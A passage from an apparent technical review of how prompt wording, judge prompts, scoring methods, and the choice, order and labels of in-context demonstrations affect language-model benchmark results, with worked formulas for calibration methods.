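A judge that accepted every answer would produce a standard deviation of zero, so a lower standard deviation doesn't by itself show that the judge is accurate. Hua and colleagues therefore asked three students to rate 3,600 responses, covering 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The judge was a good substitute for a human rater on most of these tasks. Its agreement with the students' majority verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.92 overall. Agreement was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also agreed least with one another.

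### Stable averages, changing answers

By the students' ratings, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the template. The share of questions with the same verdict under all templates was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA, 68% on MATH, 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. This is reasonable for average accuracy but not for single answers. On MATH, average accuracy and the ranking of the models barely changed, yet the verdict changed on about a third of the sampled questions. A constant verdict can also mean that the model is always wrong. GPT-4.1-mini, which produced the SimpleQA responses, answered only 15.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly in *Same Question, Different Answers*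 (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), so much of the 88% probably reflects consistently wrong answers.

Gains and losses can cancel, as in the earlier example of two prompts that each got 80 of 100 reviews right. A smaller case shows this question by question:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Questions 5 to 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | wrong | wrong | right | right | all right | 8/10 |
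| Template 2 | right | right | wrong | wrong | all right | 8/10 |

If a new template corrects g of n answers and makes b others wrong, accuracy changes by (g − b)/n, but (g + b)/n of the answers change between right and wrong. With n = 10 and g = b = 2, accuracy stays the same even though four of the ten answers change. Stable accuracy is therefore no help to someone who needs the answer to one particular question.

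Faghih and colleagues looked for this pattern in 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They paraphrased the questions, and the models answered in free text without random sampling. An LLM judge and a separate entailment model, which tests whether one text follows from another, rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. Human raters checked about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92–98% had the same meaning.

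GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when each question was scored by its most frequent verdict across all wordings. But the two verdicts differed on 16.5% of questions, and 30.8% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting verdicts. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, while up to 47% of the sets had conflicts.

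Some of these conflicts do not involve a correct answer. The possible verdicts on the factual benchmarks were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 was correct on 9.1% of the original questions and on 6.8% by the most frequent verdict, so at most 15.9% of questions can have moved into or out of "correct". The reported mismatch was 21.8%, so at least 5.9% of questions must have switched between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

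*Prompt multiplicity* is the name that Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, give to this combination of similar accuracy and different individual answers. They measure it by ambiguity, the share of questions on which at least two prompts lead the model to different choices:

α = (1/n) Σ_k max_{i,j} 1[G(p_i(x_k)) ≠ G(p_j(x_k))].

Here G(p_i(x_k)) is the model's choice for question x_k under prompt i, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Llama2-13B-Chat had an accuracy of about 35% with a standard deviation below half a percentage point, but an ambiguity of about 60%. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy but an ambiguity of 31%.

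An earlier workshop paper, *On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation*, describes more than half of the responses on benchmarks such as Med-HALT as changing between correct and incorrect. The definition of ambiguity also counts a switch from one wrong option to another. Ambiguity can only rise as a tester adds prompts, and Med-HALT had 20. Those prompts differed in the order of the options, not in wording. Ganesh and colleagues also scored the answers with a form of log-likelihood, so some of the scoring problems described above may have affected the 60%. The results of Faghih and colleagues are better evidence about rewording because they come from checked paraphrases and written answers.

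How to deal with a wrong answer depends partly on whether the model gives it consistently. In an example from Ganesh and colleagues, Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct both chose the wrong treatment for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. When the options were reordered, Llama3-8B changed its answer, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. Asking again in another form would expose Llama3-8B's error, but exposing Llama3-8B-Instruct's would require an outside source of facts.

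The same pattern appears in medical applications. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that paraphrasing changed the answers of four image-text pathology models on 8–23% of items but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. In tests of Llama 3 70B on a clinical task, *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that prompts with similar accuracy could have very different rates of changed answers, so choosing the most accurate prompt does not guarantee a stable one.

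### The judge's own sensitivity

An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so rewording its instructions might change its verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this on 25 judges, using 880 items from existing human-labeled datasets. The judges had to say whether a statement was true (factuality), rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, pick the more relevant of two passages, or pick the better of two responses (preference).

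Each item came with two instructions that asked for the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" A judge can also contradict itself when the prompt stays exactly the same, so Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated each prompt and calculated

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep,

where JSS_para is the share of items with the same verdict under both wordings, and JSS_rep is the share with the same verdict when the prompt is repeated. For example, Claude Haiku's coherence ratings matched on 79.2% of items after rewording and on 99.8% after repetition, so rewording cost 20.6 points of agreement.

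| Task | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|
| Coherence | −0.181 |
| Factuality | −0.057 |
| Preference | −0.045 |
| Relevance | −0.034 |

The averages exclude judges that agreed with themselves on less than 90% of repeated prompts, because such judges have little agreement left to lose and so can look more stable than they are. After allowing for the tendency of models from one company to share weaknesses, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a loss of more than 0.02, their threshold for practical importance, only for coherence and factuality. Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale. When they reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss shrank from 0.181 to 0.074.

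Other changes to a rating prompt can have effects of similar size. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) reordered the descriptions of the five scores, or replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. These changes altered about 16–28% of GPT-4o's ratings, and more for some smaller judges. The percentages probably overstate the effect somewhat, because they include ratings that would have changed if the same prompt had been run again.

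Neither study tests the kind of judge that Hua and colleagues used. Their judge compared a response with a known correct answer, which is usually easier than rating quality or checking a fact from memory. They obtained nearly the same ARC-Challenge results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. But they did not reword the judge's prompt, so the judge's sensitivity to wording remains unmeasured. If the judge scores all 12 templates with the same prompt, a bias that affects them equally will not create a difference between them, but it can make scores hard to compare with those from a study that used a different judge prompt.

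A judge can also be too lenient. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), a judge accepted more than half of the answers that exact matching had rejected, for every answer type except dates. For questions about a person's job, it was less strict than human raters, partly because the model's answer could list more or fewer jobs than the reference.

### When software has to read the answer

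Scoring errors are still large with current models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% with log-likelihood scoring but 45.7% when a program extracted the answers from its text. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with log-likelihood scoring and 85.9% with extraction. Either method can therefore give the lower score, and changing the method can reverse the order of two models.

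Small decisions about string matching can matter just as much. The cybersecurity model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% with exact matching and 80.0% on the same responses with prefix matching, which checks only how a response begins. In another test, a program could parse only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. The benchmark excluded the other 998 and reported 100% accuracy. Counting them as errors would give 0.2%. Gemma-4 scored 70.9% under a standardised procedure that included using an LLM to extract and judge the answers.

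None of the eight benchmarks set out to test whether models follow a format, so Berriche and colleagues treat these differences as measurement errors. In a working system they can be real failures, because a program that accepts only A, B, C or D can't use the response "The capital is Canberra", even though a person could. A benchmark can separate formatting errors from wrong answers by reporting both the share of readable responses and the accuracy when answers are scored by meaning.

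The strongest claims about prompt sensitivity do not hold when the scoring method changes. A 50-point swing under log-likelihood scoring or exact matching is weak evidence that a model's knowledge depends on the template, since average accuracy usually changes by only a few points when answers are scored by meaning. Individual answers still vary with the wording of the prompt, both when people grade the responses and when the paraphrases have been carefully checked. Format errors also still matter when software must parse the output, and the strict score may be the relevant one in those cases.

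## The choice, order and labels of the examples in the prompt

The choice, order and labels of the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt affect accuracy even when the template and the scoring rule stay fixed. A demonstration such as "Review: Superb acting and a clever plot. Sentiment: positive" shows the model one of the permitted answers, what the texts to come are like, and that a one-word verdict follows each review. It is also evidence about the rule that links reviews to verdicts.

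In conventional machine learning, labelled examples serve mainly to teach the rule. In prompts, the rule often matters less than one would expect.

### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, either with their correct labels or with labels drawn at random from the permitted ones. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels usually still scored higher than prompts without demonstrations.

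To find out which parts of the demonstrations did help, Min and colleagues kept the labels random and damaged something else as well.

| Further change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences in place of the inputs | 3–16 points lower in most tests |
| Random English words in place of the permitted labels | 5–16 points lower |
| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | about as low as with no demonstrations, or lower |

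The figure for random English words applies to ordinary log-likelihood scoring. In a reversed method, where the model assigns a probability to the input given each label, random words reduce performance by at most 2 points.

With two permitted labels, a random label is correct about half the time, and the examples still show the labels, the inputs and the format. A model that learned in pretraining to associate praise with the word "positive" can then answer without learning anything from how the examples pair inputs with labels. The experiment therefore shows that models often don't need the prompt to pair inputs with the right labels, but it doesn't show that they ignore the pairing.

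One exception was GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, which lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts. Random labels can also reduce accuracy more when there are more labels to choose from. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, asked three models to match descriptions of animals with "dog", "cat", "bird" or "fish". Accuracy was 78–92% with correct, balanced labels in the demonstrations and 45–73% with random labels, only about a quarter of which were right.

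### Flipped and meaningless labels

Demonstrations that contradict a model's prior knowledge are a stricter test. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) flipped the demonstration labels in six two-label tasks, so that favourable reviews, for example, were labelled "negative". Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label. The correct answers for the test inputs were not flipped, so a model that followed the flipped labels would score below 50%.

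The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels in the prompt to 22.5% with every label flipped. Following the flipped labels perfectly would have produced 9.7%, so the model followed them most of the time. The original GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance, and small models in other families often stayed above it.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Knowing what these words mean doesn't help a model classify film reviews, so it has to use the demonstrations to work out which label goes with which kind of review. Small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored close to chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above it.

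Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points, but it made the PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. With flipped labels, the tuned models' accuracy never fell below guessing, whereas the untuned models' accuracy fell as low as 31%.

The results of the label experiments are compatible if a model's answer combines prior knowledge with evidence from the demonstrations. Log odds are convenient for illustrating this because contributions from separate pieces of evidence can be added. In an invented example, prior knowledge contributes 2.2 in favour of the correct label, equivalent to a probability of 0.90. A full set of consistent demonstrations contributes 1.6 in a small model and 3.2 in a large one, for or against the correct label depending on how the demonstrations are labelled.

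| Labels in the prompt | Small model: probability of the correct label | Large model: probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.2 + 0 = 2.2, or 0.90 | 2.2 + 0 = 2.2, or 0.90 |
| Flipped | 2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6, or 0.65 | 2.2 − 3.2 = −1.0, or 0.27 |
| "foo" and "bar" | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6, or 0.83 | 0 + 3.2 = 3.2, or 0.96 |

Random labels roughly cancel out, so testing with them reveals little about how strongly a model responds to consistent labels. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "skill recognition" for selecting a rule known from pretraining and "skill learning" for inferring a new one from the prompt. Skill recognition is enough for a sentiment task with random labels, but not for one whose labels are "foo" and "bar". The section on inference about a hidden task describes this idea in Bayesian terms.

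### Can small models follow flipped labels?

Later studies largely agree that model size influences the effect of flipped labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 16 demonstrations per prompt and more test inputs, and flipped labels again affected the larger models more. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* and found that accuracy was usually significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, even with as many demonstrations as would fit.

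Krishna Kumar (2025) argues in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that models with 1 to 12 billion weights cannot flip their labels at all. An instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5% on film reviews with eight correctly labelled demonstrations. With flipped labels it scored 47.4%, far below its zero-shot accuracy of 90.4%, but this means it followed the flipped rule on only about half of the reviews.

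The paper's main statistic, the "semantic override rate", adds nothing to this because it is zero by definition. It counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible in a two-label task. The prompts also included an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, which contradicts the flipped demonstrations, and eight demonstrations is far fewer than the 32 in Wei and colleagues' two-label prompts.

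In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models learned flipped labels from the prompt, including some with just over a billion weights. This seems to contradict Krishna Kumar's result, but the study used a different standard. It treated the flipped label as the correct answer and looked for improvement as demonstrations were added, so a model that moved from 10% to 50% agreement with the flipped rule would count as learning. By Krishna Kumar's standard, the same model would fail. Together, the results suggest that small models shift partway towards a flipped rule but seldom follow it consistently. Training can take them further. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did badly when "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, but combining fine-tuning with demonstrations did much better.

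### The order of the examples

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with four film reviews as examples, two positive and two negative, in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar gap with only two examples. A small GPT-3 model scored 88.5% when a negative review came before a positive one and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

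No order of the examples was good for every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 varied very little across prompts on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was 7.3 points when the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences.

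More recent models show smaller effects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the effect of changing the order with the effect of changing the demonstrations themselves. For each task they drew 10 sets of demonstrations and put each set into 10 orders. If a_ij is the accuracy with set i in order j, then

order sensitivity = (1/10) Σ_i SD_j(a_ij),

selection sensitivity = (1/10) Σ_j SD_i(a_ij),

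where SD_j is the standard deviation over the orders and SD_i the standard deviation over the sets. Averaged over 15 models, order sensitivity was 2.0 points and selection sensitivity 2.3. For GPT-5-nano, the only proprietary model, the figures were 2.3 and 2.0.

A standard deviation of 2 points typically means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. This is much smaller than the 40-point gaps of 2021, although Li and colleagues also used more demonstrations per prompt, between 8 and 28, and balanced the labels. In tasks where the model writes out a solution, performance was 46% more sensitive to the choice of examples than to their order, compared with 9% in classification. As in the earlier work, good orders did not transfer. The best order for a set of school mathematics problems was no better than average on competition problems, and vice versa.

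### Three biases

Lu and colleagues found that when an order of examples failed, the model was usually giving nearly the same answer to every input. Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases in GPT-3.

Majority label bias is a model's tendency to repeat the most frequent answer in the prompt. If three of four demonstrations are positive, the model answers "positive" too often. The bias also affects factual questions. Given four statements of the type "Obama was born in", each completed with its answer, GPT-3 repeated one of the four answers in 50.2% of cases, when it should have done so in 24.7%.

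Recency bias makes a model more likely to predict answers that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can do so even when most of the examples have a different label. When three positive reviews preceded a single negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of test reviews negative. This bias explains much of the effect of order, because reordering the examples changes which label comes last.

The third, common token bias, comes from pretraining. DBPedia is a dataset of short descriptions in 14 equally common categories, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the categories, how often the model predicted a label correlated with the label's frequency on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67. This bias also affects zero-shot prompts, and no choice of demonstrations is guaranteed to remove it.

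### When examples lower accuracy

A single demonstration can lower accuracy, because it makes one label both the most frequent and the most recent. On DBPedia, the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. The same seems to happen in *Delta-KNN* (2025), a study of Alzheimer's detection. Most methods of choosing one demonstration brought performance well below the zero-shot level, probably because one example can show only one diagnosis. Performance recovered when the prompt included more examples and both diagnoses, and it peaked at four examples.

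Adding demonstrations does not always improve accuracy. On TREC, where the model classifies questions by type, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 47.4% accuracy with no demonstrations, 60.2% with four and 45.6% with eight. Zhao and colleagues chose these demonstrations at random without balancing the labels.

In the extreme case, every label in the prompt is the same. Liu tested six untuned models with up to 8 billion weights on prompts containing eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by the description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% with seven cats and one dog in the prompt and 0% with eight cats.

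These percentages cover only the test items about dogs. A model that always answers "cat" would score 0% on these items but 50% on an even mix of cats and dogs. As a remedy, Liu proposes ending the prompt with a correctly labelled example of another class. Putting a dog last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but this was also measured only on dogs, so the model may have switched to answering "dog" every time.

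Nonsense labels had a similar effect. When the demonstrations used five made-up labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave 42–67% of the probability to those labels and less than 0.2% to "dog". The models treated the labels in the prompt as the list of permitted answers, as Min and colleagues' results would suggest. The problem may be milder in ordinary use, because an instruction-tuned Llama model with the usual chat format showed a gap of only 18 points between balanced and identical labels.

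### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues observed that the biases often shift all the probabilities in one direction but leave positive and negative inputs distinguishable. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive, but it would have been 94% accurate if it had answered "positive" only when that label's probability was above 0.68. Contextual calibration estimates such a threshold without any labelled data.

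The derivation starts from a simplifying assumption. Let C be the context, meaning everything in the prompt except the test input x, and suppose that the probability of label y is proportional to the product of two factors:

p(y | x, C) ∝ e(y, x) × b(y, C).

Here e(y, x) is the evidence for the label in the input, and b(y, C) is the bias due to the demonstrations, their order and the label words. An input without content, such as "N/A", contains no evidence for either label. Its e is therefore the same for all labels, which leaves p(y | N/A, C) ∝ b(y, C). Dividing one by the other removes the bias:

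p(y | x, C) / p(y | N/A, C) ∝ e(y, x).

Suppose a sentiment prompt gives "N/A" a probability of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and gives a test review 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability for the test review | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Review divided by "N/A" | 0.857 | 1.333 |
| After rescaling to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the answer from positive to negative, because the input's probability of 0.6 for "positive" is lower than the 0.7 that the model gives an input with no content under the same prompt. With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

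Zhao and colleagues averaged the label probabilities that the model gave for three inputs: "N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string. With four demonstrations, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, and reduced the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations from 10.9 to 1.3 points. The correction made little difference where there was little bias to remove. On film reviews, the same model's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.3%.

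### Batch calibration and the limits of correction

Contextual calibration depends on the doubtful assumption that "N/A" is neutral. On film reviews, with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without correction. With correction, it ranged from 69.1% when the empty input was "the" to 79.4% when it was "the man." The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) adds that such estimates of the bias can be inaccurate when the input has more than one sentence. This fits the weak results on RTE, where each input is a pair of texts. With eight demonstrations, contextual calibration lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 66.2% to 65.5%.

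Batch calibration, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the empty input with real ones. It estimates the bias towards each label as the model's average probability for that label over a batch of M unlabelled test inputs,

b(y, C) ≈ (1/M) Σ_i p(y | x_i, C),

and then divides by it as before. If four reviews have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 for "positive", the average is 0.7. The first two remain positive and the other two become negative.

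This works if the batch contains about as many positive reviews as negative ones. If nearly all of them are positive, a high average is correct, and dividing by it introduces an error. Suppose an unbiased model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.85 on such a batch and 0.80 on one favourable review. The ratios are 0.80/0.85 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.20/0.15 = 1.33 for "negative", so the corrected probability of "positive" is 0.41 and the right answer becomes wrong. Very small batches carry the same risk because their mix of labels can be lopsided by chance.

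Both methods also assume that the bias is the same for every input. Neither can help when the demonstrations make the probabilities for positive and negative inputs overlap, because moving a threshold does not separate them. This may be why Lu and colleagues still found large differences between orders after contextual calibration, even though average accuracy was much higher. In Liu's test with identical labels, contextual calibration left a gap of 40 points. Since both methods adjust label probabilities, they are better suited to log-likelihood scoring than to free-text answers.

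### From tens to thousands of examples

GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, whereas many later models accept 100,000 or more. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) used this room to put hundreds or thousands of demonstrations in the prompt, which they called many-shot in-context learning. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), such prompts can work substantially better than few-shot ones, and researchers usually pick one random set of demonstrations and reuse it for every question.

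In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested a long-context version of Llama-2-7B on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. The gain is large partly because ten demonstrations cannot show all the labels in a task with 77 or 151 of them.

Order also became less important. On every dataset, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. De Wynter also found that order mattered little with many examples (see the next section). Some of this stability comes from higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly guessing will change its answers for almost any reason.

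The choice of demonstrations mattered less when the prompt had room for more of them. On Banking-77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, retrieving demonstrations with similar wording beat a random selection by 51.5 points when the prompt had room for one and by 4.9 points when it had room for 1,500. Using the same random set for every question takes less computation than retrieval, because the model can process the set once and reuse the result.

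Random shuffles do not include the worst orders. When Bertsch and colleagues grouped 1,169 demonstrations by label, accuracy was 25.7 points lower than with a random order. Pasting a spreadsheet sorted by label into a prompt would produce the same arrangement. Su and colleagues found that adding demonstrations did not remove sensitivity to format either, since the separator between them still affected scores.

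Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model mostly looks up relevant demonstrations in a long prompt rather than combining all of them into a refined rule. To test this, they restricted attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one part of a text to another, so that each demonstration could draw only on others nearby while the test input could draw on all of them. Accuracy was almost as high as with full attention. On the task with 151 labels, the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B levelled off early, and some of the improvement came from the models giving fewer invalid labels.

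### Worked solutions and reasoning models

For mathematics, demonstrations usually contain a worked solution as well as the answer, and a model can write the solution. In one method from Agarwal and colleagues, a model attempts each problem several times, and only the solutions with correct answers go into the prompt. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) notes that this worked better than ordinary demonstrations over a wide range of prompt lengths. The paper uses a simpler version, which shows the model the correct answer and asks for an explanation.

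Examples in the prompt can hurt reasoning models, which already write out a long solution of their own. The 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, one of the first open reasoning models, reported that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance, and advised users to describe the problem without examples.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested R1 and other models with up to 128 worked solutions. On mathematics, R1 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B improved steadily as the number of solutions grew. Models without a reasoning mode gave unstable results, and Llama-3.3-70B sometimes got worse. R1's improvement is compatible with its developers' advice to use zero-shot prompts, because the first few examples could lower accuracy even if adding more then raises it. Testing that advice would require comparing the best many-shot result with a plain zero-shot prompt on the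 same problems.

Chung and colleagues also found that order can matter more with longer prompts. They put the same demonstrations into five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. The deviation was small for classification but grew with the number of demonstrations for mathematics and for questions about detective stories, in both Qwen2.5-14B and the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. The reassuring results of Bertsch and colleagues may therefore not hold for tasks that need several steps.

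To find better orders for the examples, Chung and colleagues converted each example into a vector and looked for a path with few sharp turns through the vectors, so that the topic changes gradually from one example to the next. The table shows GPT-5.2's accuracy in per cent.

| Task and order | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, original order | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
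| Geometry, smoother order | 81.2 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Detective stories, original order | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Detective stories, smoother order | 80.5 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 88.3 |

Order still matters for a strong reasoning model, though only by a few points. Extra examples helped GPT-5.2 with the detective stories but made no difference in geometry. With more examples, the benefit of a smoother order shrank in geometry but grew with the stories, so it is too early to conclude that sensitivity to order always increases with longer prompts.

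The best way to choose examples differs between worked solutions and labelled texts. Averaged over five models, demonstrations with questions similar to the test question helped with bank enquiries but did worse than dissimilar ones in geometry, number theory and detective stories. Two geometry problems can be worded alike but need different methods, so a solution to one may mislead the model on the other.

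Chung and colleagues believe that reasoning models learn procedures from the solutions. To test this, they kept all the geometry questions and answers but replaced every solution with a copy of the first one. With 128 demonstrations, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 70.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 67.0% to 65.8% for Qwen3-8B, so the correct solutions evidently help somewhat. But Qwen3-8B had scored 57.6% with 16 demonstrations. It kept more than 8 of the 9.4 points it gained by going from 16 to 128, even though nearly all the solutions belonged to the wrong problem. As with Min and colleagues' random labels four years earlier, most of the benefit didn't depend on pairing each question with its correct solution.

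## Examples that do not resemble the test inputs

In most of the studies so far, the demonstrations and the test inputs came from the same dataset. Outside benchmarks, people often reuse a prompt on material its author did not have in mind. The domain can change, as in the earlier example of using film reviews as demonstrations for a kettle review. "Unpredictable" is usually praise for a plot but a complaint about a kettle, so a cue from the demonstrations can mislead the model. The dialect can also change, for example if the demonstrations are in standard English but a test review reads "Pure dead brilliant, so it was", which is high praise in Glasgow.

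Both cases are covariate shifts, because the inputs change but a favourable review still counts as positive. (The section on learned regression covers proofs about such shifts in simplified models.) The shift should do some harm, because Min and colleagues found that demonstrations help partly by showing what the inputs look like, and here they show the wrong kind of input. The labels and layout also help, and they stay the same.

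### Classifying ordinary text

Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar tested examples that differ in distribution from the test inputs in *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* (2025), an ICML workshop paper. They studied changes of domain and dialect, and adversarial inputs (texts designed to fool a model). Accuracy was significantly lower than when the demonstrations and test inputs came from the same distribution, and it fell further as the number of demonstrations grew.

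The lower accuracy could mean that the new texts were harder. The effect of adding demonstrations is more informative, because it can appear on the same test inputs, whose difficulty does not change. It also reverses the usual pattern, in which more demonstrations help. The abstract describes accuracy as "inversely proportional" to the number of demonstrations, though probably not in the literal sense that doubling the number halves the accuracy.

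As an alternative, Hatanpää and colleagues dropped the demonstrations and described the test data in the prompt. For example, a prompt might ask for the sentiment of "a product review written in Scottish English". Across six families of open models, these zero-shot prompts performed as well as few-shot prompts with matching demonstrations. The method requires knowing where the inputs come from. It also suits tasks the model already understands, since naming a dialect or a domain cannot convey an unfamiliar labelling rule.

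Knowledge from pretraining may also reduce the harm from poor demonstrations. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2025) compared in-context learning with two simple classifiers. On average, it behaved more like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, than like logistic regression, which fits a formula to all of them. When the demonstrations had little relevance to the test input, the language models outperformed both classifiers, probably because they could use knowledge from pretraining.

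Other researchers keep the demonstrations but change how they choose or present them. Xu et al. (2026), in *Toward Robust In-Context Learning*, search for demonstrations without access to the target domain. They use other out-of-distribution data as a stand-in for it and require the chosen examples to be diverse. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, have the model consider an explanation for every possible label. Both methods improved robustness to out-of-distribution inputs.

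### Nine artificial tasks

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used artificial tasks because models can often classify film reviews from prior knowledge alone. The inputs were strings, graphs and mazes, mostly built from arbitrary symbols. In the reversal task, the alphabet included "gfx", "chtte" and a shrugging emoticon.

The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE, with 1.89 million predictions per model. Prompts contained 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 demonstrations, either alone or with a description of the task, the program code behind it, an instruction the model had optimised automatically, or step-by-step reasoning for each demonstration (chain of thought). The table shows the best accuracy for each task, averaged over models.

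| Task | Question for the model | Best average accuracy (%) | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Does this string of 0s and 1s have an even number of 0s? | 80 | 100 |
| Pattern matching | Does this string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 50 |
| Reversal | Is the second part of this string the first part backwards? | 61 | 100 |
| Stack | Do these operations on a list produce this result? | 73 | 50 |
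| Hamiltonian path | Does this path visit every point of the graph exactly once? | 89 | 100 |
| Maze completion | Do these moves join the two pieces of the path? | 77 | 100 |
| Maze solving | Do these moves lead from the start to the exit? | 63 | 50 |
| Vending machine, checking | Is this final balance correct? | 81 | 10 |
| Vending machine, sum | What is the final balance? | 16 | 5 |

De Wynter mislabelled 5% of the items to guard against memorised answers, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score 95%. By that standard, the models essentially solved pattern matching. The averages for reversal, stack and Hamiltonian path exclude at least one model because some of the longer prompts did not fit.

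Accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 demonstrations in seven of the nine tasks, far more than the handful in a typical few-shot prompt. But some prompts included the rule, so the model only had to apply it. The task description for parity, for example, states that a string with an even number of zeros gets the label 1. Prompts with only demonstrations test learning more directly. Accuracy with these prompts started much lower but improved faster, and with 100 demonstrations they gave the best result of any prompt on maze completion.

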